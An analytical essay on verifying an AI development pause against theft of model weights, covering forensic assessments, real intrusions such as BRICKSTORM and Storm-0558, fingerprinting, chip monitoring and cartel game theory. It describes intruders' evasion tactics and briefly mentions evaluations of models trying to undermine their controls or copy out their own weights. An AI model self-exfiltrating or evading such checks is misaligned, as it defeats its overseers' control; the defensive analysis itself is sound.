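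Inference verification also covers only one route for stealing weights, which is hiding them in the model's answers. It can't detect an insider who copies the files, a thief who takes a backup or anyone with physical access to the machines. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes attacks that read weights from a machine's hardware without touching the software that serves the model, so the answers would be normal throughout. These other routes matter more during a hold, because the less a developer uses the held model, the fewer answers a thief can hide data in and the more likely the thief is to try another route.

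The earlier example gives a rough idea of how much this matters. In that example, the chance that a thief has the weights after five years of silence is 19%. Suppose that a third of the thefts that would never be discovered are carried out through the model's answers, and that better monitoring makes all of these discoverable. The share of thefts that are never discovered then falls from 30% to 20%, and the chance that a thief has the weights after five years of silence falls to 15%. If the thieves switch to a route that nobody monitors, that chance stays at 19%.

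## What can a later search for traces of an intrusion prove?

A thief who gets past the monitoring may still leave traces, such as a login at an odd hour or a program that nobody at the company installed. A compromise assessment is a search, at a chosen time, for traces of a past or present intrusion. A developer could order one when a pause begins, to check whether somebody already has the weights, and repeat it during the pause. If the searchers find an intruder, the pause's participants will know that the developer was breached. More often the searchers will find nothing, and the participants will have to judge how strongly that suggests there was no intrusion.

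### The steps of an assessment

CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, has published official instructions for investigating break-ins. CISA's *Cybersecurity Incident & Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2021) are meant for government agencies that suspect a serious incident, but much the same steps suit a search that starts without any suspicion. For a developer holding weights, they would look like this:

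1. The searchers set the scope, meaning the machines, accounts and dates they will examine. It should include every machine that has held a readable copy of the weights, the backups, and the systems that control who can reach them.
2. They collect logs from the edge of the network, from inside it and from individual machines. Where a machine needs closer study, they copy its whole disk and its memory. The memory shows which programs are running and is lost when the machine is switched off.
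3. They search this material for known traces, such as files or internet addresses from earlier attacks.
4. They look for odd behaviour by comparing activity with a baseline, which is a record of what is normal on that network.
5. They put the findings on a timeline and follow them up. If a suspicious account also logged in to another machine, that machine comes into the scope and the search starts again there.
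6. They report what they found.

The playbook warns that often the hardest part is working out whether an incident has occurred at all.

CISA's *Technical Approaches to Uncovering and Remediating Malicious Activity* (2020), written by cybersecurity agencies from five countries, recommends looking for heavy use of compression programs, because thieves often pack files together before taking them out. It also warns against alerting the intruder, who may change methods if the victim blocks the intruder's internet addresses or resets passwords too early. For the same reason, it advises searchers not to discuss their work over the network they are searching.

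### A thief who has already left

An intruder who is still on the network has to keep something there, such as a running program, a connection or a spare account. Searchers can find these by examining the machines as they are today. It is much harder to detect that somebody copied a file three years ago. The computer records at most the date when somebody last opened the file, and the next ordinary use overwrites that date, so searchers need a record from the time of the theft.

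Thieves who want weights also have less reason to stay in a network than most spies. A spy who reads an official's email wants next month's email too, but a thief can leave after copying the complete model. During a pause, there may be no newer model to wait for. An assessment that finds no intruder is therefore much stronger evidence that no one is in the network now than that no one stole the weights earlier.

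An intruder who steals data may leave few traces. Since March 2025, Mandiant has investigated a series of intrusions at American law firms, technology companies and other organizations by suspected Chinese spies, who use a hidden program called BRICKSTORM to keep their access. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) reports that in at least two cases the intruders copied an entire virtual server, one of the simulated computers that companies run on shared hardware. They never switched the copy on, so the security software inside it never ran. They could take what they wanted from its disk and then delete the copy. In the paper's sample log, the copy existed for less than half an hour. The management system recorded the copying and the deletion, but a later search would find those records only if the log existed and the searcher checked it.

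### Why evidence expires

The BRICKSTORM intruders went undetected for an average of 393 days, according to Yoder and colleagues, but logs are usually kept for only 90 days. If a victim discovers an intruder after 393 days, 90 days of logs cover only the last 23% of the stay. If the intruder was equally likely to copy the weights on any day of the stay, there is a 77% chance that the logs from that day no longer exist.

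The five-nation guidance recommends keeping logs for at least a year. A year of logs would cover most of a 393-day intrusion, but only the last fifth of a five-year hold.

Some machines record little evidence in the first place. BRICKSTORM's operators prefer to target network appliances, such as firewalls and the systems that manage virtual servers. Companies often leave these off their inventories and cannot run ordinary security software on them. Kutscher says some have so little storage that investigators may struggle even to confirm an intrusion.

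The intruders also destroy evidence. In several cases they had removed BRICKSTORM from the victim's machines, and investigators found it only in old backups. They created accounts to install the program, then deleted them. Yoder and colleagues never saw the same copy of the program, or the same internet address for controlling it, at two victims, so a list of traces from one case is of little use in the next. The intruders installed one copy after the victim had begun to investigate, with a timer that kept it silent until a date months ahead, presumably so that it would outlast the investigation.

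Even when a search finds an intrusion, missing evidence can leave its extent unknown. Mandiant warns that an organisation that can't prove how far an intrusion went may have to assume the worst and say so publicly. For a developer in a pause, the worst case is that the thief has the complete model. If searchers found a two-year-old intrusion near the weights but no logs from that time, the developer would have to tell its partners that the pause might have failed, even with no evidence that anything had been copied.

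### The Microsoft signing key

Microsoft had this problem with a signing key, a far smaller secret than a model's weights. A company uses this secret code to mark digital passes as genuine, so anyone who has the key can forge passes that the company's systems accept. In May and June 2023, a hacking group linked to China, which Microsoft calls Storm-0558, used forged passes to read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. The fullest account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of American officials and private experts.

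The US State Department, not Microsoft, noticed the intrusion. It did so in mid-June because it had paid for extra logging and had written its own rule to flag unusual access to mailboxes. Microsoft first assumed that the hackers had stolen logins or infected some devices. On 26 June it realised that they were using passes signed with a key it had created in 2016, and that its own systems had not issued them, which meant someone else had the key. Microsoft inferred the theft from the way the hackers used the key, and had no trace of the copying itself.

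Microsoft then listed 46 hypotheses about how the hackers had got the key, ranging from an insider who took it when it was created to a quantum computer that could break the encryption. For each one, a team tried to prove how the theft had happened, that it could not happen the same way again, and that the company would now detect such a theft. Nine months after the discovery, Microsoft still did not know how or when it had lost the key. The theft could have happened at any time between 2016 and May 2023.

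For a while Microsoft said it knew how the key had been stolen. Its *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) said that a system had crashed in April 2021 and saved a snapshot of its memory with the key inside. It said staff had then moved the snapshot to a less protected network, where the hackers had probably taken it through an engineer's account. But Microsoft had never found a snapshot containing the key, and it had no logs of the theft because it had not kept them long enough. The company realised soon after publication that its account was wrong, but corrected it only in March 2024, after repeated questions from the Cyber Safety Review Board. The board objected that customers had relied on the account for six months to judge their own risk. Partners in a pause would have the same reason to object if a developer announced more than its search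 had established.

Storm-0558 broke into Microsoft's corporate network in 2021 through the laptop of an engineer who had joined when Microsoft bought another company. The hackers had probably compromised the laptop before the purchase. Microsoft has no direct evidence that this break-in led to the theft of the key. But because Microsoft didn't notice that the laptop was compromised before connecting it, the board questioned how well the company checks the businesses it buys for intruders. Such a check is a form of compromise assessment.

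Moving terabytes of weights should leave more traces than moving a short key like the one Storm-0558 took from Microsoft, at least while the records last. But Microsoft would probably still not know the key was gone if Storm-0558 had never used it, and a developer might not get even that clue, because a thief can use stolen weights without going near the owner's systems.

### What a clean result is worth

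The value of a clean result depends on the assessment's sensitivity, which is the chance that it finds a theft that has in fact happened. Let r be the chance of a theft before the assessment and s the sensitivity. If the assessment finds nothing, the chance of a theft falls to

r(1 − s) / (1 − rs)

In the earlier worked example, the chance that a thief had the weights after five years of silence was 19%, or about 20%. Suppose 1,000 developers are in that position and 200 of them have had their weights stolen. An assessment with a sensitivity of 50% finds 100 of the thefts. The other 900 developers get a clean result, but 100 of them (11%) are also victims.

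| Assessments, all clean | Remaining chance of a theft |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| One with 50% sensitivity | 11% |
| One with 90% sensitivity | 2.4% |
| Two with 50% sensitivity, independent | 6% |
| Two with 50% sensitivity and the same blind spots | 11% |

The last two rows differ because a second search helps only if it can find thefts that the first one missed. Two firms that read the same logs and look for the same known traces will miss the same thefts. Most pairs of searches would fall between 6% and 11%. To get more from a second search, a developer should probably change the evidence as well as the firm, for instance by having one team read network records and the other examine old backups.

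The formula assumes that an assessment never reports a theft that didn't happen. False alarms would change the result only a little. If searchers wrongly reported a theft in 10% of cases where none had occurred, a clean result at 50% sensitivity would leave a 12% probability of theft instead of 11%.

A bigger problem is that the sensitivity figure has to apply to the thefts still undetected at the time of the assessment, and ordinary monitoring has already discovered most of the easy ones by then. In the example behind the 19%, there were 140 unnoticed thefts. The victims would eventually have discovered 22 of them without an assessment, but would never have discovered the other 118. Suppose an assessment finds 90% of the first group and 10% of the second. It then finds about 32 of the 140, a sensitivity of 23%, and a clean result lowers the chance of a theft from 19% to 15%. A clean result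 from a firm that truthfully advertises finding 90% of ordinary intrusions could therefore still be weak evidence that no theft occurred.

Old thefts cause a similar problem. Suppose that a theft was equally likely at any time in a five-year hold, and that a search at the end finds 90% of thefts from the period its logs cover but only 10% of earlier ones. From a starting chance of 20%, a clean result would leave:

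| Logs kept for | Overall sensitivity | Remaining chance of a theft |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 14% | 18% |
| 1 year | 26% | 16% |
| 2 years | 42% | 13% |
| 5 years | 90% | 2.4% |

With 90 days of logs, the search is hardly worth doing. A developer that keeps logs for only a year could still get down to about 2.4% by searching every year, since each search would cover the previous year. But it can't do this retroactively for the time before the pause. In the earlier example of a model finished a year before the pause, there was a 17% chance that a thief already had it on the first day of the pause. On the same assumptions, a clean search that day would lower the chance to 2% with a full year of logs, but only to about 13% with 90 days.

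### Has anyone measured the sensitivity?

All these sensitivities are invented. There seems to be no published figure for the share of real thefts found by compromise assessments, and certainly none for thefts of model weights. CISA and Mandiant explain how to search but don't estimate how often a search succeeds.

Some evidence suggests that searches find intruders whom monitoring has missed. Yoder and colleagues know of several customers who discovered BRICKSTORM by scanning their backups. The Stack, a technology news site, quotes Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, as expecting many organisations that search to find that the group using it has been in their systems for some time. But nobody knows how many other victims searched and found nothing, so we cannot use these cases to estimate the sensitivity of a search.

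Researchers could stage thefts to measure how often a search detects them, though the results would apply only to thieves about as skilled as the testers. One team would break in and copy a dummy file the size of the weights, and another would look for traces without being told whether or how this had happened. To test searches for old thefts, the organisers could first delete the logs that would have expired by the time of the search.

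Measuring the searchers' sensitivity would take many trials. If they found 10 of 20 planted thefts, the 95% confidence interval for their sensitivity would run from about 27% to 73%. If the probability of a real theft was 20% before the search, then after a search that found nothing it could be anywhere from 6% to 15%. To show with 95% confidence that their sensitivity was above 90%, the searchers would have to find 29 planted thefts in a row.

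A more modest test is to replay a known attack and see what traces it leaves. CISA did this after the Microsoft intrusion. It could not forge the passes without the stolen key, but it imitated the rest of the attack and concluded that the hackers could not have read the mailboxes without creating entries in one particular log. So anyone who had kept that log and knew what to look for could have found those entries. A developer could test each route to its weights this way and learn which thefts would show up in its records, though not how often thieves choose those routes.

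### Does AI help the searchers more than the intruders?

The evidence from 2026 does not settle whether AI helps intruders or defenders more. Mandiant reports that both use it but doesn't compare how much each gains. It describes malicious programs that query a language model as they run, to evade detection, and another program that used an AI tool already on the victim's computer to help find login credentials. It says mainly that defenders use AI to get more done. It still attributes the vast majority of successful break-ins to ordinary human and technical failures. Those conclusions rest on investigations from 2025, and the models available to both sides have improved a great deal since then.

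In principle, AI should make searches considerably better where the records survive. A model can read years of logs that no human team could get through, and may notice a weak pattern spread over many machines. A developer can also search the same records again whenever a better model comes out, so a thief has to hide the theft from tools that don't exist yet. A pause would reduce this advantage by slowing the arrival of better models. AI helps least with old thefts, which are already the hardest to find, because the logs may have been deleted.

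### What an assessor can sign

If a search finds no traces of an intrusion, a careful assessor could sign a statement such as "In records covering these dates, we found no evidence that anyone copied these weights from the systems listed here without permission," but could not honestly certify that nobody had copied them.

Some security companies promise more certainty, such as Integrity360, whose *MDR Services* page says that a compromise assessment can "Prove 'clean bill of health' to interested parties". If each developer had a 20% chance of having lost its weights before the assessment, and the assessment detected half of such thefts, one in nine developers given a clean bill of health would still have lost its weights.

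Guzhevskiy (2026), in *Compromise Assessment Report*, says that a report should describe the scope and method, the timeline of any attacker activity, the findings and the repairs needed. For partners in a pause, a list of gaps would be at least as useful. It should include the machines nobody examined, the missing logs and the date of the oldest surviving record. The assessor could also say, for each of RAND's 38 attack methods, whether the surviving records would have revealed it.

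It is not obvious who should do the search. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) accredits firms that investigate break-ins, which gives some assurance of competence. But under the NCSC's *CIR Standard Level 1* (2022), the firm always follows the client's instructions, and it doesn't lose marks if the client rejects its advice or rules out part of the search. That is reasonable when only the client needs the answer. In a pause, the partners need it too, so they would have to see the instructions as well as the result, or agree on the instructions beforehand.

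Mandiant has the experience but belongs to Google, which develops frontier models and would probably be a party to the pause. CISA can send teams to search the networks of US government agencies, but a Chinese partner is unlikely to accept its word about an American developer. A joint team from several countries would be more credible, but its members would learn where the weights are and how the developer protects them, which is much of what a thief needs to know. The developer could limit this by letting the team check the records without taking copies, though its members would still remember what they saw.

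### The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026 both companies began bringing in outside evaluators, who already have some of the access and independence an assessor would need. None of their assignments appears to include a search for intruders.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had started to receive access like an employee's. Anthropic asks evaluators for expertise in assessing what models can do and in understanding how such tests go wrong. Its other large partner, the consultancy Accenture, will test models and their safeguards and assess whether the models behave as intended. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) also says that embedded evaluators can verify that a company keeps its safety commitments and can report incidents. That could be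 stretched to cover a commitment to protect the weights, but checking that a company follows its security rules is different from searching its logs for signs of theft.

At OpenAI the assignments are narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations that will examine the alignment of its models, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to find out whether models try to undermine the controls on them (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). This might uncover a model trying to copy its own weights out, but not a human thief. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). Sam Altman had promised employee-level access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it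 won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of organisations but agreed that the programme falls short of the promise.

The companies could extend these arrangements to a search for stolen weights, but they would need to add people who can investigate break-ins, because testing a model for deception doesn't prepare someone to read firewall logs. Confidentiality would also be a problem. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. It would have an even stronger reason to remove details of how it stores its weights.

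But METR did have the right to say that Anthropic had removed evidence, and to say whether the findings depended on that evidence. Apollo Research obtained a similar right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work at OpenAI. An assessor looking for signs of weight theft would need both rights. It could then tell the partners that it had searched three years of logs and found nothing, and that the company had refused to let it see the backups.

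## Can a theft be discovered from the thief's use of the model?

A thief can remove traces of the theft from the victim's network, but has to run the stolen weights somewhere to benefit from them. Other people may then recognise the model, notice the chips it runs on, or wonder how the thief became so capable so quickly. This evidence doesn't depend on the victim's logs, so it could reveal a theft that every search of the network has missed.

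### Recognising the weights

A fingerprint is a feature that lets an owner recognise a copy of its model, and some fingerprints arise by accident. Before training, a developer sets the model's weights to random numbers. Many arrangements of the same weights give identical answers, much as a company works the same way if its staff swap desks and take their phone numbers with them. Training changes the weights to improve the answers, so it is unlikely to move the model from one equivalent arrangement to another. The initial random arrangement therefore survives training and can be used to identify copies of the model.

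*Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2025) describes a way to test whether two models share an origin by comparing their embeddings, the tables that hold a list of numbers for each token. The method finds the rearrangement that best lines up one table with the other, then calculates how likely such a good match would be between unrelated models. Two models that started from different random numbers don't match, even if developers trained them on the same data.

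On LeaFBench, a set of models used to test such methods, this one classified every case correctly, while four earlier methods had accuracies between 81% and 99.6%. It also recognised models after further training on trillions of tokens. But nobody had tried to disguise the copies in LeaFBench, and Zhang and Goldstein acknowledge that some disguises might defeat their method.

The comparison also requires the copy's weights. An owner might get them if the thief publishes the model or police seize a drive. During a pause, inspectors might compare two partners' models. The method needs only one pair of tables at a time, so a machine that both partners trust could compare the embeddings without either partner handing over a complete model. This could reveal that one partner had stolen from the other, but only if the thief showed inspectors the stolen model.

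### Recognising the answers

An owner who can't get the weights of a suspicious model may still be able to query it. *The Shape of Ownership* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a fingerprint for this situation, called PROSE. The owner chooses a subject, such as mathematics, and a secret set of sentence structures, then trains its own model to use one of those structures when stating its conclusion on that subject. The words and numbers vary from answer to answer, so the sentences look ordinary.

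To test a suspect, the owner asks 100 new questions on the subject and counts the conclusions that use a secret structure. Sun and colleagues estimated that an unmarked model would do so by chance in at most 2.95% of its answers. To keep the chance of wrongly identifying an unmarked model below 1 in 1,000, they set the threshold at

100 × 0.0295 + √(100/2 × ln 1,000) ≈ 21.5

which they rounded up to 22. A model with more matches than that counts as a copy.

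The test found the mark in all 57 combinations of marked model and conditions, including after compression and further training, and in none of the unmarked models. This is a good result for small models. Those in the main comparison had 3 to 7 billion parameters, while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion.

Other fingerprints have done worse against a host trying to defeat them. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) found that such a host could defeat ten published fingerprints, with success rates from 65% to 100%, while keeping the model useful. PROSE is newer and was not among the ten.

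Nasery and colleagues also mention two real cases. In 2024 the makers of Llama3-V withdrew the model after outsiders showed that it derived from MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, which they had not credited. One clue was that Llama3-V could read rare inscriptions in an ancient Chinese script. The same year, an anonymous user posted a model called miqu-1-70b, which turned out to be a private model that Mistral had shared with early users. In both cases the copy was already public when people recognised it.

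A watermark is a pattern hidden in a model's text, so an owner could in principle find it in text the thief generates with the stolen model, without having to query the model. Usually the software that serves the model adds the watermark by favouring certain words, and a thief who has only the weights doesn't have to run that software. Some researchers have trained the pattern into the weights instead, but the owner still needs enough of the thief's text to test for it.

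If an intelligence service runs a stolen model on its own machines, outsiders see neither the weights nor the model's answers. Marks are therefore most useful against thieves who publish the model or sell access to it. The developer also has to add a mark before the theft. A copy stolen a month before a pause would lack a mark added on the first day of the pause, although it would still have accidental fingerprints.

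### Checking what declared chips compute

Partners in a pause can also watch the chips. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the task into checking that declared work is what its owner claims and checking that there is no undeclared work. In a declared data centre, this could happen as follows:

1. The operator declares which models it is running or training.
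2. Security features in the chips, or devices attached to the cables between them, record what the chips do.
3. A trusted machine repeats some of the declared work and compares the results.
4. Power meters help estimate how much computing the centre did in total, which should expose any large job missing from the declaration.

If a partner declared a permitted model but ran a stolen one, inspectors could discover this by rerunning part of the work on the declared model and comparing its answers with the recorded ones. The answers would not match, provided that the inspectors chose a part that had used the stolen model and the records had not been falsified.

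Baker and colleagues add whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence to the technical checks. They think each approach could eventually verify compliance on its own, but expect that cheats could evade the technical ones until researchers solve several open problems. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need less preparation, but their success depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are.

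The proposals for monitoring chips cover work that uses thousands of chips for several months. That threshold is about right for catching a thief who is building a stronger successor, but far too high for catching one who only runs the stolen model, since one copy may need only a single server. Monitoring chips can therefore protect a pause meant to buy time for research much better than one meant to stop a capability from spreading.

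### What undeclared chips leave open

A thief who had a choice would run the model on chips that nobody inspects. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how large a secret data centre has to be before outsiders can find it. It measures size in H100s, an Nvidia chip widely used for AI.

| Size | Power | What is visible from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | About 10 MW | A large cooling plant, unusual for a building of that size |
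| 1,000 H100s | About 1 MW | Cooling equipment like that of a hospital or hotel |
| 100 H100s | About 0.1 MW | Nothing distinctive, since everything fits in a 12-metre container |

In one test, a program that searches satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all the smaller ones. Small installations are also hard to identify from electricity records, because millions of ordinary businesses use about as much power as 100 H100s.

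These limits assume that nobody is hiding the building. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that a state could hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though the larger size would be difficult to conceal. The research group Epoch AI counted 20.2 million AI chips, of which 15.7 million had a known owner. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the others, which would leave around a million untraced, enough for such a site.

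A theft makes such a site more dangerous. In the earlier breakout example, a well-equipped team needed 30 months to reach a dangerous level from the permitted model and 9 months from the stolen one. Suppose that team had a million chips and a hidden site has 100,000. If research speed grows with the square root of computing power, the hidden site would need 95 months from the permitted model and 28 from the stolen one. An undetected site would therefore reach the dangerous level within a five-year pause only if it started from the stolen model.

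*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking chips instead of looking for buildings, partly because secret data centres may be too hard to find. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a global registry and a chain of custody, a record of everyone who has held a chip since it left the factory. Auditors could then look for missing chips. This should work fairly well for new chips because very few companies can make them. If it does, inspectors need to find the chips that are already hidden only once, when the agreement begins. Any they miss could stay hidden for the whole pause.

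A large data centre is also hard to keep secret because the people who work on it might talk. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* lists researchers, operators, hardware sellers and air-conditioning technicians among them. It expects whistleblowers because states would probably sign such an agreement only if many people were worried about AI. This argument is reasonable for signatories but weaker for a state that refused to sign. Such a state wouldn't need to hide its data centres anyway, and satellites can show that the data centres exist but not which model they are running.

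### How the United States detected the Soviet bomb

Even if nobody sees the model or the chips, others may notice what the thief does with them. The first Soviet atomic test shows how much outsiders can learn this way, and how late they can learn it.

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in Kazakhstan on 29 August 1949. On 3 September, filters on an American weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska picked up radioactive debris. This was the American detection system's 112th alert. Natural events such as earthquakes had caused the previous 111 (Burr, 2009).

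In a cautious first report to President Truman on 9 September, the CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, described "an abnormal radio-active contamination" in the North Pacific, according to Foreign Policy. More flights followed, and the navy tested rainwater. Within two weeks American and British scientists had confirmed an atomic explosion, and the Americans had concluded that the bomb used plutonium. Truman announced the test on 23 September, 25 days after it happened.

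The United States detected fallout from the first Soviet nuclear test within days, but Klaus Fuchs had described the plutonium bomb to a Soviet courier more than four years earlier. The fallout revealed that the Soviet Union had a bomb and what kind it was, but not that spies had helped.

The timing of the Soviet bomb might have raised suspicion. American intelligence had considered mid-1953 the most probable date, and a CIA office repeated that estimate three days before Truman announced the Soviet test. At a congressional hearing in October, Senator Edwin Johnson asked why the Soviets would "stumble on to the very best way" to build a bomb without help. Hillenkoetter credited the skill of Soviet scientists. British police arrested Fuchs a few months later, and his spying turned out to be part of the real answer.

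The Soviet bomb came almost four years before the expected date, and Burr writes that espionage saved the Soviets a year or two. The rest of the surprise came from a bad forecast. Someone who suspected spying from the timing alone would have been right, but would have overestimated how much the spying helped. Anyone who infers a theft of weights from a rival's unexpected progress needs a good forecast of what the rival would have achieved without stealing, and forecasts of AI progress have often been poor.

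A secret AI project would also be harder to detect than a bomb test. A nuclear explosion in the open air spreads debris that scientists can identify, but a running model leaves no such trace. Outsiders would have to notice an unusually good cyberattack, a surprising discovery or a powerful new model, and the thief can often choose whether to reveal these. Stalin's government failed to keep its bomb test secret because it didn't know about the American detection system, but an AI thief can read in advance about most of the methods that partners in the pause might use.

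### Independent discovery and distillation

A rival can also make sudden progress without stealing anything. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The statement doesn't reveal whether they found the same weaknesses, but two developers with similar models made the same sort of breakthrough within months of each other. If one of them had been a secretive foreign laboratory, some people would probably have suspected theft.

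Distillation, or training on another model's answers, is harder to distinguish from theft because it also transfers capabilities. In September, American agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) describes billions of tokens taken through millions of requests since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". Some companies used networks of resellers to get around American restrictions on customers' locations.

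The agencies wrote that Moonshot AI used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. They did not allege that Moonshot had stolen Anthropic's weights. Distillation combined with Moonshot's own research could explain why the two models' programming scores were so close, though someone who knew only the scores might suspect theft.

The public evidence for the accusations is limited. The agencies name the source models but don't show how they traced the data. They also say that data collected until mid-2025 was used to train DeepSeek's R1, which came out early that year, although they may have meant later versions. The White House had made a similar accusation in April. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that Trump's adviser Michael Kratsios argued that distillation lets foreign companies release models that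 appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. The Chinese embassy called the April accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer.

A mark in the answers of a rival's model doesn't show whether the rival stole the weights or distilled the original model. In the PROSE experiments, a model trained on a marked model's answers could also pass the ownership test, even when only 5% of its training data concerned the marked subject. Comparing the weights works better, because a distilled model normally starts from its own random weights. Moonshot has published Kimi K3's weights, so Anthropic could compare them with its own. A match would be strong evidence of copying, but the lack of one would show much less, since a thief may keep the stolen model private and publish a different one.

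A developer could reduce the ambiguity during a hold by giving the held model a mark that none of its public models has. If that mark appeared in a rival's model, the rival could not have picked it up by distilling the public ones. Either someone had stolen the weights, or some of the held model's answers had leaked, perhaps through an evaluator or a data set. The developer would have to avoid training its public models on the held model's answers, because that could pass the mark on to them.

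A calculation with invented numbers shows how much these other explanations matter. Suppose partners think there is a 20% chance that a rival has stolen the held model. They would expect a sudden jump in the rival's abilities half the time if it had, and 20% of the time if it hadn't. Seeing a jump then raises the chance of theft to only 38%:

(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.2) ≈ 0.38

If a pause also restricted distillation and independent research, so that an honest rival would make such a jump only 5% of the time, the same observation would raise the chance of theft to 71%. A strict pause would therefore make surprising progress both rarer and stronger evidence of theft.

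### Whether the evidence would come in time

How early each kind of evidence could appear depends on the thief's plans. Nobody has tested these methods on a real theft of frontier weights, so the entries below are judgements based on how each method works.

| Evidence | If the thief plans one attack | If the thief builds a stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Marks in the weights or answers | Too late, unless the thief publishes or sells the model first | In time only if outsiders get access to the copy or its answers during the work |
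| Checks on declared chips | Probably never, because one server is enough | Perhaps within weeks or months of the start, if the checks work |
| Search for hidden data centres | Probably never | Perhaps before the work starts, but only for large sites |
| Spies, defectors and intercepted messages | Possibly before the attack | Possibly before the work starts |
| Unexplained progress | During or after the attack | After the thief has a better model, and only if it shows |

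Only intelligence gathering has a realistic chance of revealing a copy that a thief has not yet used. Baker and colleagues note that states already have intelligence agencies and may be able to use them without the other side's cooperation, but that third parties find the results hard to verify. Partners also can't count on intelligence arriving quickly. Decoded telegrams took more than four years to expose Fuchs, although a defector exposed Alan Nunn May within weeks.

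Participants have more ways to catch a thief who is building a successor, but the time they have depends on how many chips the thief has. In the breakout example, they have about six months to notice a thief with the full million chips and about 25 months if the thief has 100,000. A larger project leaves less time but is easier to find, so the two effects partly offset each other. If the thief is a state outside the pause, its large data centres may be in plain view, but participants would still have to discover within those six months that the model inside is stolen.

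## What happens to a coordinated pause when nobody can show that it still holds?

Partners in a pause cannot be sure whether the others are keeping the agreement or whether an outsider has stolen the weights of a model held under it. Embedding evaluators in each company, which Amodei considers the key step in making any pacing commitment verifiable, would help with the first question. It would help much less with the second, because a company can comply fully and still have its weights stolen. The partners will therefore sometimes see worrying signs that they can neither confirm nor dismiss, and they need to decide in advance how to respond.

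### Price wars that nobody caused

Cartels have a similar problem. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models a group of firms that agree to produce less to keep the price high. Each firm can see the market price but not how much the others produce. If the price falls, a firm can't tell whether another firm secretly produced more than its share or customers happened to buy less.

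The firms in the model agree on a trigger price. Whenever the market price drops below it, they all stop cooperating for a fixed time, and each produces whatever is most profitable for itself. Then they resume cooperating. A firm that cheats earns more today but makes one of these price wars more likely, and if the price wars are long enough, cheating is unprofitable overall.

So no firm cheats, but price wars still break out whenever demand is weak. Every firm can work out that the others have kept the agreement, but they all fight the price war anyway, because if they let low prices go unpunished, cheating would become profitable and the cartel would collapse.

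In a pause, a report of theft could have the same role as the low price. A developer might report a theft in good faith because its monitoring wrongly suggests that another partner has copied its weights. If the partners ignore every report they can't prove, a partner that does steal has little to fear. If they resume development after every such report, false alarms will interrupt a pause that everyone is keeping. With a 10% chance a year of a convincing false report and a two-year interruption after each one, the pause would be in force for an average of 10 years in every 12, or about 83% of the time. If the first false report ended the pause for good, the pause would have a 59% chance of lasting five years.

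The comparison is limited because a price war leaves the market much as it was, while partners who resume development for two years will have stronger models. They could pause again, but only at a more dangerous level of capability, unless they destroyed what they had built.

Retaliation also does nothing to deter a thief from outside the agreement, who may want the pause to end. It could at least give each partner a reason to guard its own weights. AI Lab Watch, a site that follows AI companies' safety practices, points out that a company can't prove how secure it is, even if it wants to, so its competitors will reasonably worry that it is doing too little. Weak security is therefore a hidden choice that harms the other partners, like secret overproduction in a cartel.

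Green and Porter assume that a cartel can't single out one suspect for punishment, but partners in a pause could respond to a suspected theft by restricting one country's access to chips while everyone else keeps pausing. However, the partners have less reliable evidence than the firms in a cartel. Every firm sees the same market price, whereas the first evidence of a theft usually belongs to the victim, who can invent it or hide it.

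### Inventing a theft and hiding one

A partner that wants to leave a pause can claim that someone has stolen its weights. The claim is hard to disprove, and it makes leaving look like self-defence. In the earlier example, there are 0.1 thefts a year and 30% are never discovered, so real thefts come to light at a rate of 0.07 a year. If there is also a 5% chance each year that some partner invents a theft as an excuse to leave, about 42% of all claims will be false.

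Partners could demand proof of a theft before letting anyone leave the pause. In the version of OpenAI's safety policy that AI Lab Watch quotes, OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable ones. But it must first "rigorously confirm" the release, publicly acknowledge the change, and stay more protective than the other developer. A similar clause in a pause agreement would rule out the weakest excuses for leaving. It would also bind some real victims who couldn't prove a theft, since even Microsoft never found out how it lost its signing key. It might be better if an unproven claim let the partners search the claimant's records but did not yet let anyone leave.

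Hiding a theft is probably the greater temptation. A developer that reports one may lose customers and face lawsuits, and its partners may blame it for ending the pause. A theft is also easier to hide if the thief keeps quiet.

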